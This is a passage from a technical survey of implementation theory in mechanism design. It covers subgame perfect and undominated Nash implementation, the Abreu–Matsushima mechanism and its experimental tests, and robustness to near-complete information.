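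In economies where three or more people all want more of the same goods, no veto power holds trivially, so condition α is both necessary and sufficient, but some rules still fail it. Bochet (2003), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation and the Walrasian Correspondence*, showed that the Walrasian rule is not implementable in subgame perfect equilibrium on the class of exchange economies with continuous, convex preferences in which everyone wants more of every good. Moore and Repullo's positive result for the same rule therefore depends on which economies the designer has to allow for.

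### A monotonic rule that no number of stages can implement

When a rule violates no veto power, condition α can be too weak to guarantee subgame perfect implementation. Vartiainen shows this with the Borda rule and the following preferences, where outcomes in brackets are tied.

| State | Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | (a, b), c, d, e | d, e, c, a, b | a |
| θ′ | (a, b), c, d, e | c, d, e, b, a | c |

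An outcome gets one point from each player for every outcome that player ranks strictly below it. In θ, a has 7 points, b, c and d have 6 each, and e has 3. In θ′, c has 8 points, b has 7 and a has 6. The rule is monotonic on these two states because player 3 prefers b to a only in θ′, which justifies dropping a there, and prefers d to c only in θ, which justifies dropping c there.

Yet no mechanism can implement the rule. Suppose one did, and let s be an equilibrium that produces a in θ. The only outcomes player 3 likes no better than a in θ are a and b, so player 3 can obtain only these by deviating alone. Consider the following profile in θ′. As long as players 1 and 2 have followed s, they continue to follow it, and player 3 aims for b wherever it is still available. After any other history, the players follow any equilibrium of the remaining game. Player 3 does as well as possible against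 the others, and players 1 and 2 have no reason to deviate because the outcome is one they both rank top. The profile is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium in θ′ with outcome a or b, but the rule selects neither in θ′.

Only player 3 would object to a in θ′. That objection can lead only to b, and no other player would pursue it further, so adding stages does not help in such a case.

With the same preferences, plurality with runoff selects a in θ and b in θ′. It also violates no veto power, because it does not select b in θ, even though b is a favourite of both players 1 and 2. But simply letting player 3 choose between a and b implements it.

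### Condition α* and unanimity

Vartiainen derived the missing requirement from this example. A rule F satisfies condition α* if there are a set D, as before, and a subset Cᵢ(a, θ) of Lᵢ(a, θ) for each player i and each a in F(θ), such that the following holds whenever a is not in F(θ′).

1. There is a sequence that satisfies α(i) to α(iv). As long as player i is the only one to have moved in it, the outcomes it has reached belong to Cᵢ(a, θ).
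2. Suppose this sequence has K = 0, and j is the only player who does not find a best in D in θ′. If an outcome b is best for j in Cⱼ(a, θ) and best in D for everybody else, all in θ′, then F selects b in θ′.

The rule satisfies *unanimity* if it selects every outcome that all players find best in D. With three or more players, a rule is implementable in subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when it satisfies condition α* and unanimity for the same D.

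The set Cᵢ(a, θ) is player i's opportunity set at the equilibrium that produces a in θ. The second part of α* resembles part (ii) of condition μ, which also deals with a deviation that leaves all the other players with a favourite outcome. But α* restricts the rule only if the others were already content with a. If one of them was not, that player could extend the chain of deviations.

In the Borda example, players 1 and 2 cannot appear in the sequence because they find both a and b best. Player 3 must therefore make every move, and part (iv) then allows only K = 0, with the sequence running from a to b. So C₃(a, θ) must be {a, b}. In θ′, b is player 3's best outcome in this set and a joint favourite of players 1 and 2. Condition α* requires the rule to select b, but Borda selects c.

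Unanimity is the same requirement as part (iii) of condition μ and is necessary for the same reason. No player will leave a path that leads to an outcome everyone likes best, whatever equilibria we choose off that path.

To prove that the conditions are also sufficient, Vartiainen let any player who prefers some outcome in D to a start a challenge, whereas the older mechanism let only h(0) do so. These players each take a turn, with the outcome still at a, before the original sequence begins. This lets a dissatisfied player obtain a favourite outcome, except in the cases covered by the second part of α*. In equilibrium, a lone dissenter must therefore have a favourite outcome, like everyone else, and unanimity replaces no veto power. The mechanism still contains integer contests, and Vartiainen accepts the usual criticisms of them.

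### Strict preferences

Most of these complications come from ties. If nobody is ever indifferent between two different outcomes, condition α* is equivalent to α(i), α(ii) and α(iii), so these three parts and unanimity are necessary and sufficient.

Part (iv) is unnecessary. Suppose a sequence satisfies the first three parts, and everyone but h(K) ranks d(K + 1) first in θ′. Then nobody ranks d(K) first, because part (iii) rules it out for h(K) and the others have a different favourite. Let another player j make a move that leaves the outcome at d(K) before h(K) moves again. The last two movers are now different, and the first three parts still hold.

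The second part of α* never applies either. If everyone except j ranks a first in θ′ and also finds b best, then b = a. But when K = 0, Cⱼ(a, θ) contains d(1), which j strictly prefers to a, so a cannot be best for j in that set.

Unanimity also need not be assumed separately if the rule selects each outcome in at least one state, as any voting rule that treats candidates alike does when all rankings are possible. Suppose all players rank c first in θ′. The rule selects c in some state, so if it did not select c in θ′, part (iii) would require a player h(0) who does not rank c first, and no such player exists.

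### A Borda example with three moves

Vartiainen's second example shows that stages can sometimes rescue the Borda rule. All preferences are now strict.

| State | Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | a, b, c, d, e | e, c, b, a, d | a |
| θ′ | a, b, c, d, e | b, c, e, a, d | b |

With four points for a first place and none for a last, a beats b by 9 to 8 in θ and loses to it by 10 to 9 in θ′. Players 1 and 2 still rank a first in θ′ and player 3 still ranks it above only d, but the rule no longer chooses a. The rule therefore violates both monotonicity and the no-veto-power condition, so neither Maskin's theorem nor the sufficient condition of Abreu and Sen covers it.

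We can find the required sequence by searching outwards from a. At each outcome, we identify each player who does not rank it first in θ′, and the outcomes that player likes no better than it in θ.

- From a, only player 3 can move, and only to d.
- From d, player 1 can move to e. Player 3 cannot move anywhere new, because d is last in player 3's ranking.
- At e, player 3 has a reversal, preferring e to b in θ and b to e in θ′.

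This gives the outcomes a, d, e, b and the players 3, 1, 3, so K = 2. Part (iv) holds because players 1 and 2 rank a above b in θ′. In the other direction, b can be dropped in θ because player 3 prefers e to b there, so K = 0. The three players do not all rank the same outcome first in either state, so unanimity is satisfied.

The sequence also gives a much simpler mechanism than the general one. Player 3 first accepts a or challenges it. After a challenge, player 1 either chooses d or lets player 3 choose between e and b.

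| Decision | In θ | In θ′ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 3's final choice between e and b | e | b |
| Player 1's choice between d and that outcome | d | b |
| Player 3's first choice between a and that outcome | a | b |

Backward induction gives the Borda winner in both states. Player 3's opportunity set at the equilibrium for θ is {a, d}, because player 1 would settle for d after a challenge. This is the set C₃(a, θ) that Vartiainen uses. In θ′ the strategies from θ still form a Nash equilibrium, with outcome a. This equilibrium fails subgame perfection only at the final choice, where player 3 would no longer pick e.

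The search works whenever D is finite, since we never need to revisit an outcome. The difficulty is the number of states. Twelve voters with strict rankings of three candidates can produce 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, different profiles, and we would have to check pairs of them.

### Voting rules when every ranking is possible

*Subgame perfect implementation of voting rules via randomized mechanisms* (Vartiainen, 2006) gives a simpler condition for mechanisms that may use lotteries. It covers rules that depend only on the players' strict rankings of the candidates and that select each candidate in some state. Such a rule is implementable if and only if it selects a in state θ′ whenever it selects a in state θ and every player either ranks a last in θ or ranks a first in θ′.

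The requirement is necessary because nobody can begin a sequence in such a case. By part (iii), h(0) must be someone who does not rank a first in θ′. That person ranks a last in θ, so by part (i) the sequence can only stay at a. The same is true of everyone who might move next.

If instead some player i ranks a neither last in θ nor first in θ′, lotteries always provide a sequence. Player i moves from a to a lottery that almost certainly gives i's worst outcome in θ but leaves every candidate some chance. Since the states differ, some player j ranks a candidate c above another candidate b in θ but below b in θ′. Player j can then shift a little probability from c to b, which makes j worse off in θ and better off in θ′.

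This means the Borda rule, which worked with two possible states, is not implementable once voters may have any ranking. Suppose six voters rank a, b, c and six rank c, b, a. All three candidates tie with 12 points, so the rule selects all of them. If the second group changes to c, a, b, candidate a wins alone with 18 points. But an implementable rule would still have to select c, because the first group ranked c last before the change and the second group ranks c first after it.

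Vartiainen extended the argument to every scoring rule, meaning any rule that gives candidates points for their places in voters' rankings and selects those with the highest total. With three candidates and 12 voters, two such comparisons force the points for second and third place to be equal, which leaves only plurality. A third comparison eliminates plurality. When four voters rank a, b, c, four rank b, a, c and four rank c, a, b, all the candidates tie. If the second group moves a to the top, a wins alone, although the rule would have to keep selecting c.

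Rules based on majority comparisons do better. Plurality with runoff passes, and so does any rule that selects a candidate who beats all others in pairwise votes and never selects one whom at least half the voters rank last. Reports on the Copeland rule seem contradictory. Palfrey reported a 1987 result by Sen that it is implementable in subgame perfect equilibrium, while Vartiainen says it is not, even with lotteries. The two claims can conflict only when the number of voters is even. With an odd number, a candidate whom most voters rank last in θ loses every pairwise vote and is not a Copeland winner. So if the rule selects a in θ, and every voter ranks a last in θ or first in θ′, then a majority rank a first in θ′. Candidate a therefore wins every pairwise vote in θ′, and the Copeland rule selects it, as required. Vartiainen requires the rule to work for any number of voters from three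 up, including even numbers, where half can rank a last in θ and the other half can rank it first in θ′.

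## Iterated deletion of dominated strategies, 1991 to 1996

Subgame perfection removes unwanted equilibria only if the mechanism has several stages. With simultaneous moves, a designer can remove many of them by assuming that nobody uses a *weakly dominated* strategy, one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. A Nash equilibrium in which nobody uses such a strategy is an *undominated Nash equilibrium*.

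Palfrey's two-stage mechanism from the previous section shows the difference. Player 1 picks b or passes, and player 3 chooses between a and c. Now they move at the same time, and player 3's choice matters only if player 1 passes.

| | Player 3 names a | Player 3 names c |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks b | b | b |
| Player 1 passes | a | c |

Player 1 prefers a to b and b to c in both states. Player 3 prefers c to a in θ, where the rule selects b, and a to c in θ′, where the rule selects a. The unwanted Nash equilibrium, in which player 1 picks b and player 3 names c, still exists in θ′. But naming c is weakly dominated there, because it makes no difference if player 1 picks b and is worse for player 3 than naming a if player 1 passes. In the only undominated equilibrium, player 1 passes and player 3 names a, which is the outcome the rule selects. In θ, naming a is weakly dominated instead,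 so player 1 picks b to avoid c.

### Removing an equilibrium without a profitable deviation

To determine whether a strategy sᵢ is dominated by sᵢ′, we have to compare g(sᵢ, t) with g(sᵢ′, t) for every combination t of the other players' strategies, including those they do not use in equilibrium. The players' opportunity sets and lower contour sets, which determine whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium, are therefore not enough. A preference reversal between two outcomes unrelated to the selected one can make sᵢ dominated. Part 1 of consistency is still necessary, but part 2 is not.

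Palfrey and Srivastava (1991), in *Nash Implementation Using Undominated Strategies*, proved that a small change in the solution concept, excluding Nash equilibria in which a player uses a weakly dominated strategy, makes almost every rule implementable. With three or more players, any rule that satisfies no veto power is implementable, provided no player is indifferent among all outcomes. The result covers the Pareto rule. It also covers plurality rule, which fails even the weaker requirements for subgame perfect implementation.

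More generally, Maskin and Sjostrom state the necessary condition as *property Q*. If the rule selects something in θ that it does not select in θ′, some player must have a preference reversal between two outcomes, and that player must not be indifferent among all outcomes in θ′. These can be any two outcomes in A, and no chain has to connect them to the selected one. If nobody is ever completely indifferent, property Q excludes only rules that respond to something other than rankings, such as how strongly people feel.

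In the mechanism that Maskin and Sjostrom use for the proof, each player announces an outcome, a state, a separate report of their own preferences, and three integers. If all players, or all but one, announce the same outcome a and state θ, and the rule selects a in θ, the outcome is a. A lone dissenter can't change this outcome, so the mechanism has to prevent a unanimous lie in some other way.

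The mechanism does this through the outcomes it assigns when the players disagree. Each player reports their own preferences twice, once as part of an announced state and once separately. A modulo game sometimes gives player j the better of two outcomes that j's neighbours announced, judged by one of j's two reports. The higher j's third integer, the more often the mechanism uses the separate report. Lying in the separate report is dominated, since that report serves only to choose something for j. If j reports honestly there but announces a state that misdescribes j's preferences, j would do at least as well with a higher third integer, and sometimes better, so that message is also dominated. If everyone avoids dominated messages, the players can therefore agree only on the true state.

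### Endless chains and bounded mechanisms

The message with the higher integer is itself dominated by one with a still higher integer, and so on without end. Each lie is thus ruled out because a better version of the same lie exists. Palfrey reproduces a two-player example in which this cannot be avoided. In one set of preferences that fits the example, both players rank a first and b second. Player 1 is indifferent between c and d in θ but prefers c in θ′, while player 2's preferences stay the same. The rule selects both a and b in θ, but only a in θ′. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column, and the pattern continues for ever.

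| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a | c | c | c | … |
| Row 2 | c | b | d | d | … |
| Row 3 | c | b | c | d | … |
| Row 4 | c | b | c | c | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

In θ, row 2 and column 2 form an undominated equilibrium with outcome b. In θ′, each row from the second onwards is dominated by the next row, which has c in place of one d, so only row 1 remains. Player 2 would never choose a column that contains a d, because column 2 dominates it, yet player 1 is supposed to abandon row 2 because of those columns.

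Jackson proposed in 1992 to exclude such constructions by requiring mechanisms to be *bounded*, meaning that in every state, each dominated strategy is dominated by some undominated one. Every finite mechanism is bounded. No bounded mechanism can implement the rule above. If an undominated row replaced the row that supports b in θ, the new row could differ only by giving c instead of d. Any other improvement would have made the old row dominated in θ as well. Player 2 would gain no new chance of getting a, so b would remain an equilibrium outcome in θ′.

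Requiring bounded mechanisms is a severe restriction if players are assumed only to avoid dominated strategies, not to be in equilibrium. Jackson had shown that unrestricted mechanisms can implement every rule under that assumption. Bounded mechanisms can implement a social choice function only if it is *strategy-proof*, meaning that nobody could ever gain by misreporting their preferences if the function were applied directly to people's reports.

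The proof is short when each player's preferences can vary independently. Let m be an undominated strategy for player i with preferences R, and let m′ be undominated for the same player with preferences R′. Fix undominated strategies for the others. If m′ is also undominated under R, then m and m′ must lead to the same outcome, since the function selects only one. If m′ is dominated under R, then because the mechanism is bounded, some strategy that is undominated under R does at least as well for the player. Either way, a player with preferences R likes the outcome the function selects for R at least as much as the one it selects for R′.

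Rules that select several outcomes are less restricted. In *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms* (2019), Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues showed that the Pareto rule is implementable in this way, which settled a question posed in 1991.

Requiring mechanisms to be bounded is much less restrictive when players must also be in Nash equilibrium. *Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms* (Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava, 1994) gives conditions for this kind of implementation that hold in virtually all economic settings. Maskin and Sjostrom present the 1994 paper's mechanism for two people dividing goods. It implements any social choice function that depends only on preference rankings and never leaves anyone with nothing. Each person either reports both people's preferences or lists two allocations.

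- If both submit reports, each person gets nothing unless they agree with the other about the other's preferences. If they do agree, they get the bundle that the function assigns them in the state the other reported.
- If only one submits a report, that person gets the better of the two bundles on the other's list, judged by what they reported about themselves. The other person gets nothing.
- If both submit lists, neither gets anything.

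Submitting a list is dominated because it always leaves the person with nothing. Lying about one's own preferences is dominated too, because a person's report about themselves affects what they get only if the other submits a list. Each person therefore reports their own preferences truthfully, and the other has to match that report to get anything. In the only undominated equilibrium, both people report honestly, and the mechanism does not use an integer game.

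But the incentive to be honest is weak, because honesty benefits a person only if the other submits a list, which is a dominated strategy. Maskin and Sjöström consider this the mechanism's most disturbing feature. They point to a 1994 mechanism by Sjöström for three or more people, in which each person reports their own preferences and those of two neighbours. The first round of deletion removes only lies about oneself. The second makes each person's reports about their neighbours match what the neighbours reported about themselves.

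### The right outcome with probability close to one

A designer can also avoid the monotonicity requirement by accepting a small chance of error. A rule is *virtually implementable* if, for any margin of error, however small, some mechanism exactly implements a rule within that margin of the original. The outcomes are lotteries that give the right outcome with probability close to one.

Palfrey's rule is not monotonic because no player has a preference reversal involving b. Replacing b with a lottery that gives b with probability 98% and a and c with probability 1% each creates the missing reversal, because moving the 1% from c to a makes the lottery worse for player 3 in θ and better in θ′.

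The same idea works whenever preferences over lotteries differ between two states. If a player maximises expected utility, the lotteries that are equally good form parallel lines or planes, and a change in preferences tilts them. The old and new planes cross at any lottery that gives every outcome some chance, so some nearby lottery is worse than that one in one state and better in the other. An outcome received for sure is a corner of the set of lotteries, and the nearby points that are worse in one state and better in the other can all fall outside the set.

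The no veto power condition also holds if the mechanism uses only lotteries that give every outcome some chance. Nobody then has a favourite lottery, because each player would always prefer a little more weight on their favourite outcome, so Maskin's theorem applies. Matsushima in 1988, and Abreu and Sen in 1991, used this approach to show that with three or more players, every rule that depends only on preferences is virtually implementable in Nash equilibrium. The designer must be willing to carry out the lottery even when it produces the wrong outcome.

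### The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism

*Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) contains a similar result that does not use integer games or assume that players are in equilibrium. It requires only that players delete strictly dominated strategies, meaning those for which some alternative does better whatever the others do. Players then delete any strategies that have become strictly dominated in the smaller game, and repeat this until none remain. With three or more players and very weak restrictions on preferences, a finite mechanism can virtually implement any social choice function in this way.

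In a simplified version with money and three players, suppose the difference between the best and worst outcomes is never worth more than $100 to anyone. The three players simultaneously submit 2,001 reports each. A player's first report describes only their own preferences, and each of the other 2,000 describes the whole state. The three first reports together form the *reference report*.

1. With probability 1% for each player, the outcome depends only on that player's first report. The mechanism picks the lottery that suits the reported preferences from a fixed menu. The menu is such that a lie costs the player at least $20.
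2. The remaining 97% is divided equally among 2,000 pieces. Piece k depends only on the kth state reports. If at least two players report the same state there, the piece gives the outcome the function selects for that state. Otherwise it gives a fixed default outcome.
3. The first player to depart from the reference report in a state report pays a fine of 10 cents. If several players first depart in the same piece, they all pay.
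4. Each state report that differs from the reference report also costs its sender a thousandth of a cent. These charges can never add up to more than 2 cents.

Each piece has a probability of 0.0485%, so changing its outcome is worth less than 5 cents to anyone. The fine is larger than that, and the expected cost of lying in the first report is larger than the fine. The original mechanism creates these incentives with small probabilities of better or worse outcomes instead of money.

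### Why only truthful reports survive

The proof is by induction on the round of deletion. Let θ be the true state.

In round 1, a strategy with a true first report strictly dominates the same strategy with a false one. Switching to the true report doesn't affect the 2,000 pieces. The change in the reference report can raise the player's fine and charges by at most 12 cents, but telling the truth gains the player at least 1% of $20, or 20 cents, from the menu.

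*Round k + 1.* Suppose that after k rounds, every remaining strategy makes a true first report and reports θ in all pieces before piece k. Then the reference report is θ, and no player departs from it before piece k. Take a strategy that reports something else in piece k, and change only that report to θ.

- If another player also departs in piece k, the change saves the 10-cent fine, because that player is now first. It costs less than 5 cents through its effect on the piece.
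- If nobody else departs in piece k, the other two both report θ, so the piece gives the right outcome either way. The player may still have to pay the fine for a later departure, but saves a thousandth of a cent.

The change therefore helps in every case, and round k + 1 deletes the original strategy. After 2,001 rounds only truthful reports remain. Nobody pays a fine, and the right outcome occurs with a probability of at least 97%. To cut the chance of a wrong outcome to at most 0.3%, the designer could reduce the menu probabilities and the fine to a tenth of their size, use 20,000 pieces, and lower the token charges.

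If everyone reports θ throughout when the true state is θ′, at least one player has misreported their own preferences and would gain by correcting their first report, because the correction gets them a better lottery from the menu. This gain does not depend on what the function selects in either state, so the function need not be monotonic.

Strict dominance also rules out false reports in mixed-strategy equilibria, because a player who uses a strictly dominated strategy with any positive probability could do better by replacing it. Palfrey notes that most earlier constructions ignored these equilibria. Jain and Lombardi (2018) modify the mechanism for rules that can select several outcomes. *Exact Implementation* (1994), by Abreu and Matsushima, shows that a related mechanism with small fines achieves exact implementation, but that mechanism relies on weak dominance.

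### How far will players follow the argument?

Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, doubted that real players would reason through so many rounds of deletion. In their example, two players each choose red or blue. Each gets 480 points if both choose red, 240 if both choose blue, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing red and both choosing blue are equilibria, but most people would expect red. Suppose a designer wants blue.

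The designer divides the game into T pieces, so that matching reds are worth 480/T points in each piece and matching blues 240/T. Each player submits a sequence of T colours, and a player whose first red comes no later than the other's pays a fine F. Starting with red is strictly dominated if F is greater than 480/T. If the other player also starts with red, switching the first choice to blue loses 480/T but avoids the fine. If the other starts with blue, switching gains 240/T and cannot increase the fine. Once both players start with blue, the same argument applies to the second choice, and so on to the last. With 100 pieces, a fine of 5 points is enough to make both players choose blue throughout, which gives each of them 240 points instead of the 480 from matching reds.

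Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that people would ignore this argument and choose red. Even a player who understands the argument can rely on it only if she believes that the other player understands it too, and that the other player believes the same of her, with one more layer of belief for each round of deletion.

Abreu and Matsushima defended their mechanism in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal* (1992). They argued that the logic of iterated dominance is widely accepted, and that the known paradoxes about common knowledge of rationality do not apply because all players move at once, without seeing each other's choices. In the three-stage mechanism, by contrast, the seller has to predict the behaviour of a buyer who has just made an irrational move. This argument answers the paradoxes well, but it does not address the doubt that people can or will reason that far. Abreu and Matsushima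 thought a designer could help by explaining the mechanism to the players, and they called for experiments.

Palfrey mentions another proposal, to rebuild the mechanism as a multi-stage game that players can solve by backward induction. Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein argued that this makes the reasoning easier. But Abreu and Matsushima's defence relies on simultaneous moves, which the multi-stage game lacks.

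### The experiment

Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested the red and blue game with 90 people at Pennsylvania State University. In a preliminary trial without a fine, people chose red 22 times out of 24. The main experiment used a fine of 90 points and had three sessions of 30 people, with 4, 8 and 12 pieces respectively. Everyone played one practice round and 14 rounds for money, with a new anonymous opponent each time.

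Matching reds were worth 120 points per piece in the four-piece game, more than the fine, so the theory did not predict a unique outcome there. In the games with 8 and 12 pieces they were worth 60 and 40 points per piece, so the theory predicted that everyone would choose blue throughout. But only about one sequence in thirty was entirely blue in the last seven rounds of those two sessions. By the end of the four-piece game, 29 of 30 people were choosing only blue.

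People who had chosen red almost never went back to blue later in the same sequence. In all three sessions, sequences began with about three or four blues on average, so having more pieces reduced the share of blue choices instead of raising it. Sefton and Yavaş concluded that people carry out only about four steps of the argument. The four-piece game is weak evidence for this, since starting with red is not dominated there. If both players start with red, each gets 120 points for the match and loses 90, leaving 30, whereas switching to blue would give zero.

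The players also earned more by not following the theory. In the eight-piece game, two people who both switched to red after four blues earned 270 points each, compared with 240 each if both had played all blue. Either could have gained another 30 points by waiting one more piece to switch, but those points were worth only 7.5 cents.

Because it may seem strange to use a mechanism to push people towards an outcome that is worse for both, a second experiment with another 90 people made blue the better outcome for both players but the riskier choice. The fine was 160 points, again enough in theory with 8 or 12 pieces but not with 4. Over the 14 rounds, 43% of sequences were entirely blue with 4 pieces and 38% with 12. With 8 pieces, 11 of the 30 people chose only blue in the first round, but nobody did in the last. Going from 8 to 12 pieces increased blue play this time, as the theory predicts,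 but most people still did not choose blue throughout.

Sefton and Yavaş did not explain the logic of the mechanism to the participants, partly because participants might have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. They suggested that an explanation would be more persuasive in the second game, where a designer could truthfully tell players that the fine would help them earn as much as possible. They also thought people might learn to choose blue if they kept the same partner, since each could respond to the other's earlier choices.

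## When players are slightly unsure of the state, 2003 to 2022

If players know the state for certain, almost every rule can be implemented by excluding dominated strategies or having players move in stages. Chung and Ely (2003), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, asked what happens to such results when players are only almost certain. A designer who suspects that players have slight doubts needs a mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes do not change abruptly when those doubts are introduced. Maskin monotonicity is again necessary for a rule to be implemented by such a mechanism.

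### Perturbations and closures

Suppose each player receives a private signal about the state, with one possible signal for each state. A *prior* gives the probability of each combination of state and signals. Under complete information, all signals match the state with probability one. An *information perturbation* is a prior whose probabilities differ only slightly from those under complete information, so the signals are nearly always right.

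The players' preferences in each state stay the same. In 1988, Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine studied the robustness of equilibrium refinements and also allowed for rare players with quite different preferences, such as a taste for telling the truth. Here players care only about outcomes, so the perturbations are milder and the negative results are stronger.

An equilibrium of a mechanism assigns an outcome to every combination of state and signals, and Chung and Ely call this assignment an *act*. An act is in the *closure* of an equilibrium concept at complete information if it is the limit of equilibrium acts along some sequence of priors converging to complete information. A mechanism implements a social choice function in the closure if it has an equilibrium under complete information and every act in the closure gives the outcome the function selects whenever all signals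 match the state.

For Nash equilibrium in a finite mechanism, the closure adds no new equilibria, because a limit of best replies is itself a best reply. For some refinements it can add equilibria, because a strategy can be undominated at every step of a sequence but dominated in the limit.

### Undominated strategies with a 1% doubt

We can see this in the simultaneous version of Palfrey's game, where player 1 picks b or passes, and player 3's choice between a and c matters only after a pass. The rule selects a in θ′. The unwanted equilibrium, in which player 1 picks b and player 3 names c, disappeared because naming c is weakly dominated for a player who prefers a to c.

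Now suppose the two states are equally likely, and in θ player 3 has a 1% chance of receiving the signal for θ′. All other signals are right. After the signal for θ′, player 3 believes there is about a 1% chance that the state is θ, where c is better than a. If player 1 passes after the signal for θ and picks b after the signal for θ′, player 3's choice matters only in θ, so naming c is strictly better and therefore no longer dominated.

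As a result, the game has an undominated equilibrium in which player 1 always picks b and player 3 always names c. Its outcome in θ′ is b. The same argument works for any positive doubt, so the closure contains this wrong outcome. Chung and Ely introduce their theorem with a game of the same form.

The theorem allows any mechanism, including integer games, and any finite number of players and states. It makes two assumptions about preferences. First, they are *hedonic*, meaning that a player who is indifferent between two outcomes in one state is indifferent between them in every state. Strict preferences satisfy this, and so do the preferences of taxpayers who ignore each other's tax bills but are never indifferent to a change in their own. Second, players prefer one prospect to another if it is at least as good in every case they consider possible and strictly better in at least one. Under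 these assumptions, a social choice function is implementable in the closure of undominated Nash equilibrium only if it is Maskin monotonic.

To prove this, let m be an undominated equilibrium that produces a in θ, and suppose that no player's lower contour set at a loses a member when the state changes to θ′.

1. By the inclusion test, m is also a Nash equilibrium in θ′. If it is undominated there too, the function must select a in θ′, as monotonicity requires.
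2. Otherwise, some players' messages in m are dominated in θ′. Perturb the information so that in θ, with a small probability ε, one of these players receives the signal for θ′ while everyone else receives the signal for θ.
3. Let i be such a player, and compare i's message in m with any other message. If the two are equally good for i in θ whatever the others do, then they are also equally good in θ′, because preferences are hedonic. If not, the others have some combination of messages t against which i's original message is strictly better in θ, since it is undominated there.
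4. Suppose the others play t after the signal for θ and their parts of m after the signal for θ′. For player i with the signal for θ′, the original message is strictly better if the state is θ. If the state is θ′, it is at least as good, because m is an equilibrium there. So no other message dominates it.
5. Playing m after both signals is therefore an undominated equilibrium for every positive ε. Its outcome in θ′ is a, so the function must select a there.

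In step 2, other players know more about i's preferences than i does. If all players are certain of their own preferences and unsure only of other players' preferences, a strategy that is dominated under complete information stays dominated. Chung and Ely accept that their test is less appropriate in such settings, for example when people trade goods and know their own tastes.

It suits contracts better, because the state often results from something one party has done. In Chung and Ely's example, an agent's effort determines an employer's future profit, and the employer is less averse to risk when profit is higher. An undominated mechanism can use this difference in her attitude to risk to make payments depend on profit. But the agent may know slightly more about the coming profit than the employer does. If the employer prefers some lottery to a fixed payment when profit is low, she also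 prefers the lottery when profit is high. Monotonicity would therefore require the same fixed payment in both cases, which gives the agent no reason to work.

Chung and Ely also proved a partial converse for three or more players. It requires preference reversals that are strict in both states, a slightly stronger form of no veto power, and, for each player and state, an outcome the player likes less than the selected one. Truthful reporting is then a strict equilibrium, so it remains an equilibrium when players have small doubts about the state. Their mechanism still uses an integer game.

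### How a challenge can change the buyer's mind

Kunimoto and Tercieux (2009), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, extended the result to mechanisms with several stages. When players have private signals, a move can reveal something about the state, so the theory has to specify what players believe after each history. A *sequential equilibrium* consists of beliefs and strategies that are optimal given those beliefs. The beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when players make every possible mistake with a small probability, as that probability goes to zero. Under complete information, sequential equilibrium gives the same outcomes as subgame perfection in these mechanisms.

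Aghion and colleagues illustrate the problem with the buyer and the seller. The item is again worth 14 to the buyer in H and 10 in L, and the price should equal its value. In this version of the mechanism, a challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 and can then buy the item for 6. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays 9 as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the item. A buyer who values the item at v accepts if v − 6 is more than v/2, which means v > 12. The buyer therefore accepts in H and refuses in L, and under complete information the only subgame perfect outcome is an honest announcement.

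Now suppose both states are equally likely and the signals have the following probabilities in each state, which come from the article's formulas with an error parameter of 1%.

| State | Both signals high | Only buyer's high | Only seller's high | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 99.99% | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| L | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 98.99% |

Signals rarely differ, but when they do, the state is almost certainly L. In one sequential equilibrium, the buyer always announces L, the seller never challenges, and the buyer would refuse any offer. We can check this by working backwards.

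- *The buyer's reply to a challenge.* The challenge is unexpected, and the buyer attributes it to a seller with a low signal. If the buyer's own signal is high, the signals then disagree, and the probability of L rises from about 0.5% to more than 99%. The item's expected value is now close to 10, so the buyer refuses.
- *The seller's decision.* The seller expects a refusal. Aghion and colleagues put the seller's payoff from a challenge at about −2 after a high signal and −4 after a low one. Not challenging gives 10.
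- *The buyer's announcement.* After a high signal, announcing L gives the buyer an item worth nearly 14 for 10, while announcing H gives a payoff of about zero.

The buyer's belief after a challenge is consistent if sellers with low signals are far more likely to challenge by mistake than sellers with high signals. The item therefore always sells for 10, even when both players are almost sure that it is worth 14. This remains true as the error parameter goes to zero.

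Under complete information, the buyer knows that the state is H and a challenge cannot change that belief, so a plan to refuse is an empty threat. If the buyer is slightly unsure, a challenge can change the belief, which makes the threat credible. The equilibrium also survives a refinement called forward induction, which rules out believing that a surprising move came from someone who could only lose by making it. A seller could gain from a challenge if the buyer accepted, so the refinement does not restrict what the buyer may conclude.

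### Why monotonicity returns

The same reasoning applies to any rule that is not monotonic. Let m be a subgame perfect equilibrium that produces a in θ, and let θ′ be a state where the rule does not select a, although monotonicity would require it to. Then m is a Nash equilibrium in θ′, and it can fail the inclusion test only in subgames that play does not reach.

The perturbation is the same as in the previous proof, except that any player may now receive the mistaken signal for θ′. Players follow m after either signal. If someone else departs from m, a player with the signal for θ′ concludes that the state is θ and that the others knew it. Continuing with m is then optimal, because m is subgame perfect in θ. Players who have departed from m choose a best reply to the others' strategies. The threats that support a are therefore credible in θ′ too.

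Aghion and colleagues state the theorem for finitely many states and for mechanisms with finitely many stages and finitely many messages at each history, then extend it to countably many messages. If such a mechanism implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame perfect equilibrium, some sequence of ever smaller perturbations has sequential equilibria whose outcomes converge to an outcome the rule does not select. The 2009 version allowed countably many messages from the start, but required best replies to exist near complete information, a condition that standard integer games can violate. Neither version requires hedonic preferences.

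This does not contradict the theorem of Kreps and Robert Wilson that limits of sequential equilibria are again sequential equilibria. As Kunimoto and Tercieux explain, that theorem assumes that every combination of state and signals has positive probability. Under complete information, all combinations with a wrong signal have probability zero.

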